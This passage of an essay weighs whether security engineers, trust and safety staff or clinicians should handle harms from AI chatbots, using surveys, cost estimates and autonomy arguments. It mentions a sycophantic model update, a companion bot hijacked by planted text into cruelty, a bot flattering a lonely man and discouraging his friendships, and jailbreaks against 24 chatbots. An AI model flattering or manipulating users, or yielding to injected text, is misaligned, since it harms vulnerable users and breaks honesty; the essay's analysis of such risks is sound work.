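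OpenAI was closer to the willing firm when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025, although it did not intend to make the model sycophantic. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and an A/B test over the expert testers who felt uneasy. Once OpenAI recognised the problem, its technical response was much like the one the hacked firm should make.

If security engineers handled only harm caused by an attack, the hacked firm's teenagers might get a trained emergency response on Friday night, while the willing firm's teenagers might wait until another department came in on Monday. Nothing about the teenagers justifies this difference, so the arrangement is unacceptable unless another team is equally ready to respond. The thought experiment supports the premise that a company's duty does not depend on the cause of the harm, but it does not settle which staff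 should carry out that duty.

The willing firm also has a problem that its security team may be unable to solve. Goerzen and Coleman argue that a platform's business model may itself be the vulnerability, and that companies do not generally pay their security researchers to find or fix such faults. A security engineer who told the firm's managers to accept shorter conversations would be criticising a commercial decision, and the managers could overrule her.

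Goerzen and Coleman think outsiders have to supply some of the pressure, as they did for ordinary security. In the 1990s, hackers told software companies about weaknesses in their products, and the companies often dismissed the problems as "theoretical". Groups such as the L0pht then released tools that made the weaknesses impossible to ignore. Many of these hackers later took jobs in the industry, where, according to Goerzen and Coleman, they became less willing to confront it. Parents, journalists and independent researchers may similarly have to keep pressing a company whose own security team reports to the people who approved the update.

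### A duty on the company does not pick a department

Even if a company must protect the teenager, it could give the job to security engineers, trust and safety staff, clinicians or a new team. So the first two premises cannot establish that security engineers should take full responsibility. They are compatible with all three conclusions, and also with leaving security engineers out.

The usual reply is that each team will leave harm with mixed causes to another. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, says nothing guarantees disaster more surely than a security team calling something a privacy problem while the privacy team calls it a security problem. Microsoft sells AI and security products, but this warning applies whether or not an organization buys them.

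For example, the hijacked companion bot may go on being cruel even after security engineers block the planted text and close the incident, because its earlier replies are still in the conversation. The security team thinks it has finished, and the trust and safety team thinks security has the case. A rule that assigns cases by whether there was an attacker would divide responsibility for one conversation at a point nobody could identify at the time.

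This is a good argument for a shared incident process in which one named person keeps the case until the user no longer needs help. That person's department does not matter much. *Who Should Own AI Risk at Your Organization?*, published by the security vendor HackerOne, makes a similar point about chatbots that say something inappropriate or explain how to hurt someone. Product, legal, privacy, public relations and marketing teams could each claim such risks, but if they all share ownership, no one will take real responsibility.

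### Whether the methods reduce harm or only reassure

Methods designed for adversaries, such as attack tests and vulnerability scores, can mislead when nobody is attacking. But other security methods, such as staged release, regression tests and incident drills, help whether an attacker or the company's own training caused the problem.

Zunger recommends several practices that apply even when there is no attacker. A team should write down everything that could go wrong, including how people might use the system, and a plan for each possibility. Its test cases should cover intended uses, confused users and attackers. It should also imagine the AI replaced by "a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires", and decide when someone more experienced would need to step in. A responsible company would not let a new hire counsel a despairing sixteen-year-old every night for months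 without anyone checking.

However, Zunger describes his basic rules as general principles of safety engineering that would work equally well for a school trip. A security team may know them well, but they are not specific to security. If the most useful methods are this general, their success is little evidence that security engineers in particular should use them.

The evidence that these methods work is also incomplete. Developers have reported large falls in undesirable replies after improving their tests and safeguards, so the premise is plausible for dangerous replies. It is unproven for injuries, because no study described so far compares injuries at companies that used these methods with injuries at companies that did not.

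A company could also adopt the security label without achieving much. Users might assume a "secure" chatbot is safe to confide in, and directors might assume the danger is gone because the security team signed a report. Leal (2025), who runs automated attacks on chatbots, warns in the commentary *Security methods, safety goals* that companies tend to staff and measure "security-only" work like ordinary security, aiming to prevent breaches. Harms that do not look like cyber incidents may then get less attention. He also warns that work labelled only "safety" can produce impressive documents about a chatbot that fails at the first competent jailbreak.

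In response, Leal proposes using security methods but judging them by how much harm they prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot injures 100 users a year, 5 after jailbreaks and 95 in ordinary conversations. A team that prevented 90% of the injuries from jailbreaks could report great success but would prevent only 4.5 injuries a year. Preventing 10% of the injuries from ordinary conversations would spare 9.5 users a year.

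False reassurance is a danger whichever department does the work. The danger is greatest if a company gives security engineers full responsibility, keeps judging them by their old measures of success, and then cuts the trust and safety team because someone else seems to be handling the problem. Sharing the work reduces the danger, provided that someone outside the security team reports on what happened to users.

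### Whether security engineers know enough

Clinicians know much more than security engineers about when sympathy becomes dangerous. Safety engineers are better trained to trace accidents without an attacker, and trust and safety staff already deal with distressed people and harmful content. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Security Chief* reports that Stamos said in the 2017 talk that his profession had "a real inability to put ourselves in the shoes" of the people it protects. He meant this as a reason to change security, but it is also a reason to let another profession lead this work.

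Lin and colleagues compare AI safety to the soundness of a building and AI security to its locks and guards. Faulty wiring can make a well-guarded building dangerous, but repairing it is not a locksmith's job, however serious the danger. Red Hat, a software vendor, likewise tells its customers that harmful output is usually a safety issue rather than a traditional security flaw, though it still advises them to manage AI risks within their existing security programmes.

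Defenders of a wider role can reply that a company needs more than expertise in distress. Security teams can often stop a release, they usually have someone on call at any hour, and they expect people to use a product in ways its designers did not intend. A clinician may recognise that an update is dangerous but have no way to halt it on a Saturday. A security engineer may also be quicker to ask whether a teenager could get past a safeguard by saying that the conversation is only a story. Security staff may be the first to notice a problem, and they should know which experts to call.

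Security engineers do have these advantages, but other staff could have them too. A company can give clinicians the power to block a release and put trust and safety staff on a night rota. xAI promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, so such cover need not be limited to intruders. Security engineers are therefore useful but not strictly necessary, though in some companies using them may be the quickest way to get a working emergency process.

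That refutes the claim that they should take full responsibility, at least as a general rule, but not the case for sharing methods. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, but still want teams that combine safety engineers, cybersecurity experts, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on such matters, suggests that security chiefs could help settle who has the authority to make each decision about AI, even when the risk lies outside the security function. They can do that without deciding how an AI should reply to a suicidal teenager.

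### How companies assign the work

Companies have no standard way to divide responsibility for security, privacy and safety. Matt Honea, the security chief at the healthcare company Hippocratic AI, writes in SecurityWeek's *Trolley Problem, Safety Versus Security of Generative AI* that some put all three in one general function while others split them into specialised teams. HackerOne says a common solution is to give AI risks to the privacy team.

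Microsoft has combined much of its security and AI safety work. According to Microsoft's *Yonatan Zunger posts*, Zunger is a deputy security chief and the corporate vice-president for AI safety and security. InformIT's *Phillip Misner*, a page of author biographies, lists a head of AI incident detection and response with a background in cybersecurity crises, a product builder who developed a framework for modelling harms, and a security engineer who works on methods for building safer AI. OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness similarly put cybersecurity and users' mental health under one executive. Both companies seem to combine specialists under shared leadership, which is closer to sharing methods than to handing everything to a security department. But we can't tell from job titles who would respond if a parent reported a child in danger, or how well that person would handle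 it.

Surveys give a wider picture, though their results look inconsistent at first.

| Source | Who answered | What they were asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | About 500 organisations | Which function has primary responsibility for AI governance | Information security 21%, risk or compliance 19%, AI-specific roles 17%, nobody 5% |
| ISACA | Respondents to its AI Pulse Poll | Who has ultimate responsibility | Board or executives 28%, chief information or technology officer 18%, security chief 13%, don't know 20% |
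| HackerOne | 400 security chiefs | Whether they are responsible for AI security and safety | Yes, over 80% |

The first row comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI, and the sample size comes from McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems. The last row comes from *AI Security vs. AI Safety* by Sprague, who runs HackerOne, a company that sells outside security testing.

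The three results are compatible, because a security chief can share responsibility for AI without being primarily or ultimately responsible for it. Security chiefs may also describe their own role more generously than their colleagues would. None of the surveys included a question about who would handle a case like the teenager's. Sprague's idea of safety, for instance, includes offensive language and the disclosure of sensitive information as well as dangerous instructions.

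Stanford HAI also reports that 72% of the organisations considered cybersecurity a relevant AI risk and 61% were actively reducing it. For physical safety, the figures were 7% and 5%. Psychological harm was not among the 15 risks listed. Most of these organisations probably do not run companion bots, so many may have been right to consider physical safety irrelevant. The report also does not break down the answers by who owned the work, so it cannot show whether security-led organisations neglect people more than others do. The figures do suggest that putting information security in charge of AI governance would not, by itself, get a company to think about injured users.

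Confidence in handling incidents is low too. Only 43% of ISACA's respondents were fairly or completely confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. In Stanford HAI's data, the share of organisations rating their response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025. But only 8% of organisations reported any incident, which would be about 40 of the 500. If only those 40 rated their response, a few different answers could account for much of the fall.

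### What the wider remit would cost

Security engineers already have a lot of work. Leal reports that his team attacked 24 leading models set up as company chatbots and exploited every one, with success rates from a few per cent to well over 60%. Sprague reports that only a third of security leaders feel they have enough in-house resources to manage AI risks. She cites surveys of 99 HackerOne customers and of 400 security chiefs but doesn't make clear which produced that figure, and her company benefits if readers conclude that they need outside help. A shortage is still plausible, because in Stanford HAI's data 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, and 48% named limited resources or budgets.

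If a company moves two of its ten security engineers to work on harmful replies, attackers may find it easier to break in. A break-in could injure users too, because a thief could publish what the teenager has confided. Suppose the move raises the chance of a major breach from 4% to 6% a year, and that such a breach would seriously injure 100 users through blackmail or exposure.

Extra expected injuries from breaches = (0.06 − 0.04) × 100 = 2 a year

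The company's users are better off on this measure if the two engineers prevent ten injuries a year by helping to catch dangerous updates, and worse off if they prevent only one. A full comparison would also include money, privacy and service failures. These numbers are invented, and no company seems to have published the real ones, so nobody can say in general whether the gain outweighs the loss.

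The answer also depends on which work the engineers take on. Sharing an existing alarm system, rollback procedure or incident template takes little work. Reading hundreds of long conversations would take security engineers away from their own work to do something clinicians do better. A company could hire more people instead of reassigning its engineers, but its security managers would still have less attention to give to attackers.

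This objection is strong against giving security engineers full responsibility without more funding, as a company trying to save money might do. It is much weaker against sharing methods and an incident process. It does not count against covering only attacks, because security engineers have to deal with those anyway.

Specialisation also benefits research. Lin and colleagues worry that blurring "safety" and "security" will dilute research and lead to the wrong policies, since the two need different tools. A funder who wants better defences against prompt injection should be able to pay for them without mistakenly funding a study of loneliness. But researchers can keep the two fields separate even if there is one telephone number for reporting dangerous chatbots.

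### Adults who do not want protecting

The premise about drawbacks covers only security engineers' existing work, but users could lose something too. Security engineers are used to blocking suspicious behaviour, recording activity and restricting access. If a company treats distress as a security matter, it may respond to an adult who mentions suicide by monitoring them more closely, limiting what they can discuss or telling someone else, and that person could start to feel like a suspect.

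As a historical reason for concern, Goerzen and Coleman describe private companies that sold hacking tools to governments. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, suspected those governments of using the tools to commit human rights abuses. Goerzen and Coleman conclude that security for some people can mean insecurity for others, so anyone who extends it should ask whom it serves. A system that identifies despairing users could protect them, but the company could also use it to remove customers whose deaths might lead to lawsuits or embarrassment.

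Adults also have reasons to want conversations that a cautious company would prevent. A widower may want a companion bot that matches his sad tone and does not suggest a counsellor every evening. A philosopher may want to discuss whether suicide can be rational. The company might be right that some people in these situations are in danger, but most adults reasonably expect to make such choices without a security team's permission.

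Respect for choice can also be a reason to change how a chatbot behaves. Stanford HAI defines autonomy as people's ability to make informed choices without AI systems unduly manipulating them. Its report gives the example of a well-being chatbot that makes clear it is not human, avoids telling people how to change their lives, and directs them to experts when the risk is high. A bot that flatters a lonely man and discourages him from seeing his friends may leave him with less real choice than one that sometimes disagrees with him.

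The company can reduce the conflict by restricting its chatbot more than its users. It could forbid the bot from encouraging suicide or claiming that it will be hurt if the user leaves. Adults could still discuss almost anything and choose a gloomy or blunt companion. Stronger measures, such as contacting another person, would need the user's earlier consent or evidence of immediate danger. A sixteen-year-old could reasonably have less freedom than an adult, though not so little that they stop confiding in anyone.

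Renaming the work would not remove the danger of too much control, since a trust and safety team can also suspend accounts, and a clinician can be overprotective. It matters more that the people who run the alarms are not the only ones who decide what sets them off. Security engineers with full responsibility might both run the alarms and set the rules for them, so this objection counts heavily against that arrangement. Security engineers could share their methods without taking over these decisions, provided that clinicians, users and people who have recovered from similar experiences help write the rules and can change them when they go wrong.

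Security engineers need guidance on vulnerable users even if their job remains limited to stopping attacks. A company could treat a distressed user who gets past a safeguard as an attacker and close their account when they most need help.
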